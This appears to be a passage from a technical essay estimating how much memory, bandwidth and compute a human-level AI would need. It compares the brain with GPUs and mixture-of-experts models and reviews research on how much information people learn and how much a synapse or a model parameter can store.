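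Computer scientists have built indexes that hold a large text in little more than its compressed size and can still find any phrase in it quickly, so saving space does not always slow access. The trade-off does exist in many cases, including the scene, but its size depends on the kind of data, and nobody knows how large it is for the knowledge in a cortex.

The evidence that the brain's language areas and language models do the same computation is also weaker than Cannell suggests. He cites experiments in which a model's internal activity predicts the brain activity of people reading or listening to the same words. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical case. Suppose the visual cortex reuses one set of weights across the whole field of view, as some image-recognition networks do, but scientists know only networks that don't. They would still find similar features at similar stages in the cortex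 and in those networks, and might wrongly conclude that the two work the same way. Similar activity is therefore poor evidence about how many weights a system needs or how it stores them.

Byrnes also tried to test Cannell's claim with numbers. If the brain uses extra synapses to save computing, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact model like GPT-3. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares one thought in the language areas with one pass forward and one pass backward through GPT-3:

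1. The whole cortex does 1e14 FLOP/s, and a tenth of it does the kind of work GPT-3 does.
2. A thought takes about 0.3 seconds, so the language areas use 3e12 FLOP for it.
3. The two passes through GPT-3 take about 3e11 FLOP.
4. GPT-3 therefore does ten times as much thinking per FLOP, the opposite of what Cannell's claim predicts.

Cannell put the two passes at about 8e11 FLOP, and thought the brain's total might be only 1e13 FLOP/s, which would lower the cortical figure to 3e11. Given the uncertainty, he considered GPT-3 and the cortex about equal. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter for a training step gives about 1e12 for GPT-3. That is about a third of the cortical figure if the brain does 1e14 FLOP/s, and about three times the cortical figure if it does 1e13. The difference is too small to show an advantage for either, especially as the comparison treats one token as one thought.

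Byrnes anticipated that the brain might save computing this way. If it does, he argued, his figure of 1e14 FLOP/s is far too high, and the card has even more spare arithmetic capacity. That is true, but Cannell's objection was about memory, and spare arithmetic capacity doesn't help a larger circuit fit on the card or reach the processor faster.

If the 10-gigabyte figure is right, bandwidth is probably not a problem. A 4090 could read that much 100 times per second, or 30 times in the 0.3 seconds Byrnes gives for one thought. He has no strict proof that this is enough but considers it very likely. If most memories are also dormant, as he argues, the system would seldom need to read everything.

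Learning may require reading more from memory. Byrnes pictures the extra capacity a learner needs as a huge number of unlikely hypotheses about the world, each with a tiny degree of belief that evidence can raise or lower. This made him take the possibility of a bandwidth limit more seriously. But he guesses that updating those hypotheses involves less than 1% of the spikes through synapses, because he thinks the cortex changes itself only when something surprises it. If each of those spikes required reading one byte, even 1% of Cannell's 1e14 bytes per second would use the 4090's entire bandwidth.

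### A large model on gaming cards

Mixture-of-experts models provide a practical test of the dispute because most of their stored knowledge is inactive at any moment. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists 675 billion total parameters, of which 41 billion are active. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes a version in 8-bit precision, which uses one byte per parameter.

To serve one user at 50 tokens per second, much faster than anyone speaks, the model does 4.1e12 FLOP/s and reads 2.05e12 bytes of parameters per second. Mistral AI is retiring the model on 31 October 2026 and replacing it with Mistral Large 4. The figures in the last column of the table are for the new model, assuming it has 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

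| One user, 50 tokens per second | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 4, on that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4.1e12 FLOP/s | 4.9e12 FLOP/s |
| Share of one 4090's arithmetic | 5% | 6% |
| Bandwidth | 2.05e12 bytes/s | 2.45e12 bytes/s |
| 4090s needed for bandwidth | about 2 | about 2.5 |
| Memory for the parameters | 675 gigabytes | 1,050 gigabytes |
| 4090s needed for memory | 29 | 44 |

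A twentieth of a card would supply the FLOP/s the model needs. Cannell is right that memory bandwidth is a much tighter limit than arithmetic, by a factor of about 40. But memory capacity is tighter still, and enough cards to hold the model provide more than ten times the bandwidth it needs.

That bandwidth is hard to use in full. The simplest way to divide a model among 29 cards is to give each card a few consecutive layers. The cards then run one after another, so only one reads its memory at any moment. At 1e12 bytes per second, reading 41 gigabytes takes 41 milliseconds, which limits the model to 24 tokens per second. To go faster, several cards have to share each layer and exchange results before the next layer can start. Data-centre processors have fast direct links for this, but the 4090 doesn't, so the connection between cards can become the limit even when each card's memory is fast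 enough.

Only 6% of the model's parameters are active for each token, which is the kind of pattern Byrnes expects. But the router chooses experts again for every token, in every layer that has them, so keeping the inactive parameters in a PC's main memory would slow the model down. If the card had to fetch all 41 gigabytes of active parameters over a 30-gigabyte-per-second connection, each token would take 1.4 seconds. In practice the card could keep the parts that every token uses, so the delay would be shorter. Byrnes's plan works much better if the active knowledge changes slowly, as it might when a person spends an hour on one subject. Mistral's model was not built to work that way, so its delays don't rule out his plan.

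### Many users at once

A server with many users can avoid much of the waiting by using each block of parameters it reads for everyone whose next token needs it. Serving 100 users at once with a dense model requires hardly more parameter reading than serving one, though a mixture-of-experts model saves less.

Suppose 1,000 people use Mistral Large 3 at once, and their requests together use every expert at every step. The server reads all 675 gigabytes 50 times per second, which takes the bandwidth of 34 cards. That is about 16 times as much reading as for one user, but it serves 1,000 times as many people. The arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of users and now takes about 49 cards, which makes it the largest requirement, though it was the smallest for one user.

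This gives big services a cost advantage over someone running a model at home. If each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day, spread evenly over the day, a company needs 144,000 customers to have 1,000 online at a time. Someone running the model alone has to buy enough memory to hold all of it, and then leaves most of the processor's arithmetic capacity unused. So even if a human-level program could run on home equipment, renting one might be much cheaper.

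Users can share a model's parameters, but each conversation generally needs its own attention cache. Attention is the part of a language model that uses information from earlier tokens. For every token processed, the model stores some intermediate results from each layer in the cache, and it reads them all again whenever it generates a new token. Without the cache, it would have to recalculate them each time. The cache grows with the length of the conversation.

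*The Bandwidth-Compute Gap* gives figures for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The model's cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 41 gigabytes for one of about 128,000. Thirty-two of the long conversations need 1.31 terabytes, many times as much as the model. These figures are not typical of all newer models, because some compress their caches.

Adding a cache of this size to the Mistral example changes the order of the requirements again. The table shows how many 4090s each requirement would take, ignoring data exchange between cards and the extra arithmetic for attention.

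| 4090s needed for | One user, parameters only | 1,000 users, parameters only | 1,000 users with 4,000-token caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.05 | 49 | 49 |
| Bandwidth | 2 | 34 | 99 |
| Memory capacity | 29 | 29 | 83 |

Once caches are included, reading memory becomes the largest requirement. If all 1,000 conversations ran to 128,000 tokens, the caches would take up 41 terabytes, and reading them would use the bandwidth of about 2,000 cards. Adding users then no longer helps, because each one adds another cache to read. Cannell similarly argues that if each copy of a model needs a terabyte of cache and the copies can't share much of it, 1,000 copies need 1,000 terabytes.

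He expects this to matter for human-level AI because its copies would have different experiences. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he estimates that a cluster of 1,000 processors could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents in real time, but only if they shared most of their skills and memories. He also thinks running many copies is more likely than greatly speeding up a single brain-sized system, because it takes extra users or copies to keep the arithmetic units busy.

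An attention cache would need a very large amount of memory to hold a lifetime of experience. A person who takes in a billion tokens of language over 20 years averages about 50 million a year. Llama's cache uses roughly 330 kilobytes per token, so one year would fill 16 terabytes, or nearly 700 cards, and the model would have to read all of it again for every token it wrote. A machine that worked at a job for years would need to summarise its experience in notes or train it into its parameters.

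## How much information a person has learned

Byrnes's case for a single graphics card depends on a person having learned no more than 10 gigabytes, or 100 gigabytes under his revised limit. Psychologists who have tried to measure what people remember mostly get far less, around 1e9 bits (125 megabytes). But their tests leave out some kinds of learning, and nobody is sure how much information those involve.

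According to the blog post *On Counting Wisps* (2015), the scientist Robert Hooke was the first to try to estimate how much information a person has learned, in 1666. He multiplied the speed of his thinking by the length of his life, which gave 2e9 bits for himself and 1e8 for the average person. Modern researchers do a similar calculation, but they measure the rate.

### Landauer's two bits per second

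Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimated how much information an adult has retained from experience, using several methods that all gave about 1e9 bits.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle described Landauer's main method. In the experiments that Landauer analysed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short pieces of music. They took a test minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help. In many experiments, a second group took the test without studying the material, which showed how many answers people could get right by guessing. Landauer used the difference between the groups to estimate how many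 bits people had remembered, then divided that number by the time they had spent studying.

Suppose that people who read a passage for 25 seconds get 75 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, and people who never saw it get 50. The readers probably knew 50 of the answers and guessed the rest. At one bit per answer, they remembered 50 bits, or two per second.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports that Landauer also found a rate of two bits per second, whatever the material. To check his own estimate, Byrnes assumed 100 bits per second for 25 years (7.9e8 seconds), which comes to 10 gigabytes. At two bits per second, the total is only 1.6e9 bits, or about 0.2 gigabytes, and leaving out eight hours of sleep a day reduces it to about 130 megabytes. To reach Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes in 25 years, a person would have to store 1,000 bits per second, day and night.

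Landauer's estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from laboratory experiments to a lifetime. It could be too high for two reasons. People in a memory experiment concentrate on something new, while much of ordinary life repeats what they already know. They also keep forgetting after the experiment ends, although Landauer used measured rates of loss to allow for this. Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, which would raise the figure, and thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

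The computer scientist Lawrence Hunter published a critique of Landauer's estimate in 1988. Landauer had estimated how much information people had stored rather than how much they could store, and he titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities".

### Recognising thousands of pictures

Picture memory seems at first to require a much higher figure. In an experiment that Standing describes, people saw 2,560 photographs once each, for 5 or 10 seconds. When later shown an old photograph beside a new one, they picked the old one about 90% of the time. Standing then tried 10,000 pictures, and people still chose correctly 83% of the time. They would get that score by remembering 6,600 pictures and guessing on the other 3,400.

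A high score doesn't require detailed memories, however. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the old and new pictures in these experiments were quite different. Someone who remembered only "a dog on a beach" could reject a picture of a kitchen. People can also miss large changes in front of them. In one well-known experiment, a man stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between him and the pedestrian, and a different man took his place behind it. Many of the pedestrians didn't notice the change and kept giving directions.

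Timothy Brady and colleagues made the test harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). People looked at 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then were shown pairs of one old and one new object and picked the one they had seen. They were right 92% of the time when the new object was a different kind of thing, 88% when it was another example of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state, such as a cabinet with its door open. They had therefore remembered much more than the name of each object.

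Brady used a method of Landauer's to turn such scores into bits. Suppose memory gives each picture one of M possible codes at random. After n pictures, a new picture will have a code that matches none of the old ones with probability of about $e^{-n/M}$. If its code does match, the person can't tell old from new and has to guess. So

$\text{fraction correct} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-n/M}\right)$

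With 2,500 pictures and 92% correct, M is about 14,000, or 2^13.8, the figure that the language researchers Mollica and Piantadosi quote from Brady's paper. A code with that many possible values takes 13.8 bits, so all 2,500 codes take 34,500 bits. Over five and a half hours, that is 1.7 bits per second, which is surprisingly close to Landauer's rate.

The estimate is a lower bound because the test measures only the detail people need to reject the wrong picture. Someone who also remembers the scratches on the cabinet gets the same score, unless the wrong picture shows an identical cabinet without scratches. The estimate also depends on the number of pictures. In the formula, a perfect score would be compatible with any sufficiently large M, and the same percentage correct on a shorter test gives a smaller M. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* extended the test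 to children aged four and six and reported 2^10.43 codes, or about 1,400. That figure may partly reflect the limited number of pictures a four-year-old will look at in one test.

Even so, 13.8 bits is a minimum only if memory works roughly as the formula assumes. A computer could recognise exact copies of the pictures just as well with about four bits for each, using a standard method called a Bloom filter. People probably store more than four bits, because they can also recognise objects from new angles and in different light, which a Bloom filter can't do. According to the review *Keeping it real*, other kinds of test have also found a smaller capacity for visual memory, although what people did remember was just as detailed.

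### What a speaker knows about a language

Another approach is to list what someone must have learned and add up the bits. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) did this for an adult speaker of English in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. For each kind of knowledge, they estimated how uncertain a learner is at the start and as an adult, and counted the difference as the amount learned.

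| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| The sounds that make up each word | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 550,000 to 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | 12,500,000 | 800,000 to 41,000,000 |

The figure for word frequency comes from an experiment in which 251 people picked the more common of two words. They were right 76.6% of the time, about what they would score if they sorted words into four levels of frequency. Choosing one of four levels takes two bits, which the researchers multiplied by an assumed vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. For grammar, they counted the ways to group the words in each of 111 textbook sentences with different structures. Knowing the right grouping for every sentence takes only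 697 bits.

The estimate depends almost entirely on word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Learning the word "accordion" narrows its meaning from anywhere in that space to a small region, though the learner may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. They used the distances between nouns in the WordNet database to estimate that learning a word supplies about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word.

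They appear to have halved this figure by mistake. Their formula for one dimension implies that narrowing the uncertainty from R to r supplies log(R/r) bits, but their formula for many dimensions gives half as much per dimension. Correcting this would raise the estimate for word meanings to 24 million bits and the total to about 3 megabytes, still well within their range.

The best guess of 12.5 million bits implies that a child learns about 1,900 bits of language a day for 18 years. At Landauer's rate, that would take only 16 minutes a day. The estimate also leaves nearly 99% of Landauer's 1e9 bits for everything else a person knows. *On Counting Wisps* recalls that Landauer later put word knowledge much higher, at 4e8 bits (50 megabytes), in a 2002 conference talk. The blogger found even that implausibly low.

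Mollica and Piantadosi left out several things they couldn't quantify, including how people use context to work out what a speaker means, how different people sound, and which words tend to follow which. Language models learn a great deal about which words follow which. The researchers pointed out that such knowledge is hard to count because it overlaps. Someone who knows that "Mary walks" is a likely sentence doesn't need to store "John walks" separately.

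### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how fast people take in or act on information. A good typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which is 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at 28 to 50 bits per second.

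From this, Zheng and Meister calculated an upper limit on how much a person could learn. Someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3e10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe 10 bits per second as the pace of a card-memorising champion, but the champion's actual rate was 18 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. The top of their range, 50 bits per second, would give 20 gigabytes. These are very generous assumptions, since nobody remembers everything they read.

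Using 10 bits per second to set a 4-gigabyte ceiling on learning assumes that people store only the kind of information they can deliberately use. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (July 2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that Zheng and Meister count only information that changes the result of a task. A typing test counts which key a typist hits, but not how hard the typist hits it or whether the typist blinks. It would also leave out the constant small corrections a person makes to stay upright on a moving bus.

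There is some evidence against that assumption. Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017), in *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, showed people a stream of pictures with words on top and told them to watch for repeated words. Each picture appeared for half a second, with a fifth of a second between pictures. In a surprise test afterwards, people recognised the pictures they had been ignoring substantially more often than chance.

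This adds to what people learn, but probably doesn't multiply it by 50. Suppose people remembered a fifth of the ignored pictures (an invented figure) and stored 14 bits for each. They would store an average of 2.8 bits every 0.7 seconds, or 4 bits per second. Adding this to Landauer's rate would triple it, but only if people kept it up all day and never forgot any of it, which is unlikely.

### Why the senses give such a high limit

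The highest estimates of what a person could have learned come from counting everything that reaches the senses. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6e9 bits per second. The optic nerve can carry at most about 1e8 bits per second, so more than nine tenths of the information is lost before the signal reaches the brain. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) uses a lower rate of 3e6 bits per second and puts a lifetime's visual input at 4e15 bits, or 500 terabytes.

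This is an upper bound because people can't learn visual information they never received. It is very loose, since most of what they receive is repetitive or useless. At Smith's rate, a person who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives more than a gigabyte and learns almost nothing.

### Memory prodigies

The most obvious evidence for a bigger memory is that some people seem to remember far more than everyone else. Kim Peek, whose case led Byrnes to raise his limit tenfold, reportedly memorised thousands of books. Suppose he knew 10,000 books word for word, at 500,000 characters each. At one bit per character, that would be 5e9 bits, or about 0.6 gigabytes. This is five times Landauer's estimate for everything an ordinary adult remembers, but a 4090 could hold nearly forty times as much.

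The claim is harder to reconcile with the limit on speed. At 10 bits per second, learning one of these books would take 14 hours, and learning all of them would take 16 years without a break. Either Peek learned much faster than Zheng and Meister think anyone can, or he knew many of the books imperfectly, and the reports of his reading don't show which. Either way, text takes up so little space that his case is weak evidence for a figure of 100 gigabytes.

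An exact visual memory would take up much more storage. Smith estimated that a person can store between 1e10 and 1e13 bits, and based the upper part of this range on a woman known as Elizabeth. In a 1970 study, she looked at a pattern of random dots with one eye and, on another day, at a second pattern with the other eye. She then reported seeing the three-dimensional shape that appears only when the two patterns are combined, so she would have had to remember the first pattern almost dot for dot.

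In Zheng and Meister's account, each pattern had 10,000 dots and she looked at it for two minutes, which makes 83 bits per second, close to the 100 in Byrnes's calculation. Zheng and Meister doubt the result, partly because the brain combines signals from the two eyes at a very early stage of vision, so she would have had to feed the remembered pattern back into that stage. They also found no later study that supported it. Even if the result is right, a person learning at 83 bits per second would need nearly 400 years to store 1e12 bits, so this experiment can't justify the top of Smith's range.

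Zheng and Meister also discuss an artist who draws detailed panoramas of cities after flying over them in a helicopter. He gets some details of the buildings wrong, but even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings after a 45-minute flight, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned only 10,000 bits, or about 4 per second. Many impressive feats of memory involve surprisingly little information, partly because people find it hard to remember even a few hundred random digits.

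### Skills and perception

Skills are more likely to account for a large amount of unmeasured knowledge. They can last decades without practice. One man trained for about 70 sessions to find particular unfamiliar objects in crowded displays, and 22 years later he still found them much faster than similar objects he had never practised on. A quiz about the objects would not have measured most of what he had learned.

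Zheng and Meister doubt that this kind of learning adds much information. They cite an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens had in effect learned that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180. That is log2(180/40), or about two bits of information, however many synapses changed. The same statistics hold everywhere in the visual field, so a brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each part.

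This explains well how a large change in the brain can represent very little information, but kittens in a striped room have unusually little to learn. Artificial networks that recognise photographs also use the same weights across the whole picture, and they still need far more than a few bits. ResNet-152, the image classifier mentioned earlier, has about 60 million parameters, or 60 megabytes at one byte each. Not all of that is information, since such networks usually compress well, but people recognise many more things than ResNet-152 does.

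The table puts the estimates side by side. The figure for 10,000 books is the one calculated above for Peek.

| Estimate | What it covers | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi | One language | 1.25e7 | 1.6 megabytes |
| Landauer | What people remember in tests, over a lifetime | 1e9 | 125 megabytes |
| Turing | Playing the imitation game | 1e9 | 125 megabytes |
| 10,000 books | Exact text | 5e9 | 0.6 gigabytes |
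| Zheng and Meister | Most that a person could take in over 100 years | 3e10 | 4 gigabytes |
| Byrnes | Everything learned, as an upper limit | 8e10 to 8e11 | 10 to 100 gigabytes |
| Smith | What a person's memory can store | 1e10 to 1e13 | 1.25 to 1,250 gigabytes |

Turing's guess is close to Landauer's estimate, though he was guessing how much a machine would need to hold a conversation, not how much a person knows. That amount looks sensible for facts and language. Byrnes's limits are 80 and 800 times higher, and ordinary facts can't account for the difference. Ten gigabytes of text would be 160,000 books, and reading one a day would take over 400 years.

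Remembered scenes probably can't account for it either. Ten gigabytes would hold a million small photographs of 10 kilobytes each. People can fail to notice when the man they are talking to is replaced by another, so they are unlikely to be storing anything like that much visual detail.

Skills could make up more of the difference. If seeing, hearing, speaking and moving each took up several hundred megabytes, together they would take up a few gigabytes. Connections between the things a person knows could also make up some of the difference, such as which memories a smell brings back or which tool might do for a job it wasn't made for. Suppose someone knows a million things, each with 1,000 connections to others. Picking out one thing in a million takes 20 bits, so the connections would take up 2e10 bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. Good compression would remove the many connections that follow from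 others, as "John walks" follows from "Mary walks".

Ten gigabytes therefore seems more than enough to hold what a person has learned. The total could reach 100 gigabytes only if people had a large store of knowledge that no experiment has yet detected. A machine might still need more memory to use its knowledge well than to store it. Landauer speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more hardware than it needs to store them.

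## How much a synapse or a model parameter can store

By the usual estimate of what one synapse can hold, a brain with 1e14 or more synapses could store several thousand times as much as ten gigabytes. Artificial networks also need spare capacity, though apparently far less. The hardware needed for human-level intelligence depends on whether a machine could do without the brain's spare capacity.

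### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

Stronger synapses are generally bigger, so their sizes give a rough idea of how much information they can hold. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a small piece of rat hippocampus. A nerve fibre sometimes connects twice to the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have carried the same signals, so they should have grown to the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely synapse size is set. The pairs were so alike that the researchers could distinguish about 26 sizes. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log2(26), or about 4.7 bits.

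That calculation assumes all synapse sizes are equally common. If some sizes are rare, the average synapse stores less information. Samavat and colleagues allowed for this in 2024 and got a slightly lower figure.

In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, the neuroscientist Danko Nikolić (2015) took Bartol's figure as 4.6 bits per synapse and multiplied it by 1e14 synapses to estimate that the brain's synapses could store at most 4.6e14 bits. He converted this to roughly 500 terabytes, but at eight bits to the byte it is only about 58 terabytes. Studies of the cortex suggest a range of 1.8e14 to 8e14 synapses, which at 4.7 bits each could store about 110 to 470 terabytes.

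These figures are storage capacities, and a synapse with 26 possible sizes may contain less than 4.7 bits of knowledge. Bartol's pairs are an example. Two synapses that always match can hold 9.4 bits between them, but they contain at most 4.7 because the second repeats the first. A synapse also has some size before the animal has learned anything. And a size difference visible under a microscope may be too small for a neuron to use, since signals between neurons are noisy.

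Byrnes makes the same distinction with an artificial network. A model with 1e11 randomly initialized parameters that has been trained on a single token could store a great deal but has learned almost nothing.

### Two bits per parameter

Nobody can list all the facts in an ordinary language model's training text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up their own facts. They used software to generate short biographies of as many as 20 million fictional people, then trained networks from scratch on these biographies alone. They used how accurately a network predicted the biographical details to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored.

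The software chose each detail at random from a fixed list, so the information in a biography is easy to work out.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | set by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

After enough training, networks of many sizes and shapes stored about two bits per parameter. Even networks without feed-forward layers, where researchers usually think a model's facts are stored, came close. At that rate, one person's details take up about 24 parameters. Recording which of the 160 million possible names are in use adds roughly four bits per person. The total for 20 million people is about 1e9 bits, or 520 million parameters. Landauer's estimate of everything an adult remembers happens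 to be about 1e9 bits too.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though that comparison depends on a guess about how much knowledge 20 billion words contain.

A network had to see each fact about 1,000 times to store two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored only one bit per parameter. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training material, the networks stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Putting a marker at the start of each useful passage, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

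Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce the knowledge a model stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A gigabyte of 8-bit parameters can therefore hold 0.25 gigabytes of knowledge, while a gigabyte of 4-bit parameters holds less than 0.18. A better rounding method might change that, since the researchers tried only one.

Morris and colleagues found a higher capacity in 2025, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. A network that learns biographies also has to learn how English sentences work and connect each fact to a name so that it can answer questions later. The training also differed, which may explain some of the gap. For factual knowledge, two bits per parameter is the more relevant figure, and one bit may be closer for facts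 that rarely come up.

### What this means for a graphics card

If a network stores two bits of knowledge in each eight-bit parameter, it needs four bits of memory for every bit of knowledge. This table applies that ratio to the estimates of how much a person learns.

| Estimate of what a person learns | Bits | Parameters | Memory at one byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 1e9 | 500 million | 0.5 gigabytes |
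| Zheng and Meister's upper limit | 3e10 | 15 billion | 15 gigabytes |
| Byrnes, original limit | 8e10 | 40 billion | 40 gigabytes |
| Byrnes, revised limit | 8e11 | 400 billion | 400 gigabytes |

Byrnes's original figure of 10 gigabytes would fit on a 4090 with the best possible compression, but not in a neural network of the kind Allen-Zhu and Li tested. The card has room for 24 billion one-byte parameters, which can hold about 6 gigabytes of knowledge. That is still nearly 50 times Landauer's estimate, so the card is too small only if people learn much more than memory tests detect.

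But the same experiments suggest that Byrnes's 10 gigabytes was too high. He started from a guess that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters can hold at most 44 gigabytes at two bits per parameter, or 79 at 3.6 bits. With those numbers, the rest of his calculation gives 4 to 8 gigabytes for a person. The experiments don't affect his least certain guess, that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as one person.

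### Guessing a model's size from what it knows

If each fact takes up a fixed amount of space in a model, the number of facts the model has stored should indicate its size. Two researchers tried to estimate sizes this way in 2026, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main models.

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from easy to very obscure. Many are about when a museum or bridge opened, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. A model can't work out a founding year by reasoning, and specifying one between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits. Li tested 93 open models of known size and found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. He then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

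The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that his code turned negative scores into zeros, although the paper said it didn't, and that this mostly helped small models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including many about researchers who share a name with someone else. When they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, which they didn't trust either. Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of a closed model.

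Li's revised paper estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The range is wide partly because a five-point increase in the score doubles the estimated size. The method also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer when unsure. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more refusals.

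*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. Ivica Nikolić gave models fragments of 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. Larger models memorize more of these texts, so he could calculate a minimum size for each model. The minimum was 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the calculated minimum was between 11% and 86% of the true size. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion, about twenty times Nikolić's minimum. Both figures could be right, so we can learn little from either method about the size of a particular closed model.

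Li's results for open models are more useful for hardware estimates. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This fits an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a network with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored about three-quarters as much as a dense network of the same total size. So a mixture-of-experts model needs at least as much memory as a dense model to store the same facts.

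Li also compared open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models did no better on his questions than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error, although they had improved greatly on reasoning tests. Sturb and LawrenceC checked this finding in several ways, and it held up each time. Li concludes that factual knowledge can't be compressed any further, but his data don't prove this, because nobody knows whether the models had reached their storage limit. The data do suggest that better algorithms may not much reduce the space a human-level system needs for facts.

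### Room for bad guesses

Byrnes originally estimated that the brain uses 100 trillion synapses to store about 100 billion bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain could store about 4,700 times that much. In June 2024 he wrote that he had been sloppy about the difference between capacity and stored information, and that it had taken him a while to understand why a learner needs so much more capacity than the information it stores.

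His explanation is that a learner has to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses. In his view, these take up most of the cortex's capacity, and only a small part holds the model of the world that a person believes and acts on.

Suppose a child hears a new word that could have any of 1,000 meanings. Each time she hears it, some meanings become a little more likely and others less. To learn from as few examples as possible, she needs a running score for every meaning. At one byte per score, this takes 8,000 bits. Once she is sure of the meaning, storing it takes only about 10 bits (log2 of 1,000). If she had room for only ten scores, she would have to drop 990 meanings near the start, probably including the right one. She could still learn the word, but she would need more examples.

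The biography experiments give some direct evidence for this trade. Networks stored two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures and one bit after 100, so a network twice as big could learn the same facts from a tenth of the exposures. People often learn a fact from one exposure. If each halving of the density cut the exposures needed by a factor of ten, networks would store 0.25 bits per parameter after one exposure, still 250 times the density Byrnes estimates for the brain. That extrapolation is very speculative, but it suggests that fast learning isn't the only reason for the brain's low density.

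The commenter AI_WAIFU had offered Byrnes a similar account, in which brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models but have far more connections than they need to store it. In this account, the extra connections help brains learn from little data and also make up for noisy neurons, dying neurons and a power supply of about 10 watts. A computer chip is much more reliable than a neuron, so a machine could leave out whatever capacity the brain uses to protect against errors.

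Cannell attributes the difference to which resource is scarce. Brains can add synapses fairly easily, but an animal's years of experience are limited. Developers of language models have plenty of text but are short of fast memory, so they train smaller networks for longer. He estimates that the brain's language areas do 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP of learning in 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, compared with 3e23 FLOP for GPT-3's training. On his account, the brain works like a much larger model trained on much less data.

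### Many connections and little experience

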